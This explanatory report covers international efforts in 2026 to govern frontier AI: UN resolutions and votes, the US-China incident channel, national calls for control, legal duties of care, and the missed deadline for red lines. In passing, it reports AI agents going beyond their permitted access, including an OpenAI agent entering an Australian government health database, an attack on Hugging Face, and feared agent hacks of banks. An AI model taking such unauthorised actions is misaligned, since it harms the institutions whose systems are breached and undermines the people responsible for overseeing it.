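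China takes nearly the opposite line in public. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation on safety at the Security Council, and said the opposing position would help some major powers try to keep their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China risks little by taking this position as long as the United States refuses. A country that is behind also gains more from shared technology and from rules that slow the leader. The offer may still be sincere, but no one has tested whether China would accept inspectors in its own laboratories.

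The two countries have nevertheless agreed on something smaller. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for incidents forbids nothing, but it could help the two governments find out quickly whose agents are attacking whom, a practical problem they would also face under a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, although they had many other reasons for the treaty.

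### The countries in between

The 22 leaders behind September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched, also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The thresholds resemble red lines, but crossing one would lead only to a meeting of states. Hindustan Times notes that the statement does not specify the thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

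France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Montreal Protocol's members also used market access to put pressure on outsiders. But Macron also told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race for frontier models.

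Even some campaigners now ask for more than bans, and want countries to act first at the national level. After the September debate, Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, that every country should immediately license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar unsafe companies from its market. His fourth demand, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities such as recursive self-improvement, is the only one that would prohibit development.

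In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within the next year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the press conference, he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one. WAM (2026) reports that he wanted assessments and terms that countries could compare, not a single model for every country. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the summit's closing declaration a political appeal, not an agreement, and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

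Many of the governments present had other priorities. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an emergency switch as a condition of buying AI, and wants a laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A country with hardly any AI chips may see a treaty that restricts them as a way to keep it poor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty met this kind of objection with its promise of civilian nuclear power, and an AI ban would probably need a similar offer.

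According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council the next day that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Governments regulate all three through licensing and inspection. The prohibition he asked for was on autonomous weapons.

### The divided vote in the Second Committee

That same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release of 25 November lists 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian reports give 42 abstentions and date the vote to 24 November. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to vote in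 December.

The resolution supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, affirms the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI, and leaves out military uses. It does not propose a ban. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states disliked the resolution's calls to share technology with developing countries and to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

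The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process before its substantive discussions. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain complained of a lack of consensus. On the other side, Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real say in the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

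The 79 to 57 vote is better evidence that states disagree about who should run the discussion than of how many want limits on AI. Norway voted no two months after its prime minister helped launch the call for control of frontier models. Russia, which wrote the resolution, has said it sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI. States have to settle who runs the discussion before they can negotiate a ban at the UN.

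### What existing law already requires

In September 2026, the lawyers Koh and Walton wrote in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Such efforts could build on existing international law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Later rulings require states to take reasonable care to prevent serious cross-border environmental harm, and lawyers debate how far the same duty applies to computer networks.

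Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Under these principles, Australia might ask whether American officials knew of the danger and what they did about it. After the attack on Hugging Face, those officials would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an incident. But a duty of reasonable care requires a government to supervise its companies and does not forbid any kind of AI. The United States and China also have not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so Australia probably could not bring the case.

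One binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, deals with AI itself. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its members to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves each member to assess whether particular uses need a ban.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

A General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations on red lines or a ministerial statement opening treaty talks would have met the Global Call's deadline, but public reports showed neither by early December 2026. The Assembly could still adopt a resolution before the year ends, though the Russian text would not count. The Nobel Peace Prize laureates who met in Rome on 4 December were still asking for a treaty.

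The call by Finland and Norway comes closest. Its signatories outrank ministers, and they accept that certain capabilities should trigger an international response. But they did not open negotiations or specify any of these capabilities. The organisers had also hoped that the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July would produce an outcome document with clear red lines. Guterres used that meeting to appeal for worldwide controls, and the next one is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

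Missing the deadline is weak evidence that states will never agree. The campaign gave them about 15 months, while negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covered weapons that armies had used since 1915. The missed deadline is stronger evidence against the organisers' description of red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival governments can agree, because governments found it easier to agree on testing, incident reports and further meetings. Guterres's timetable for a framework runs until November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.
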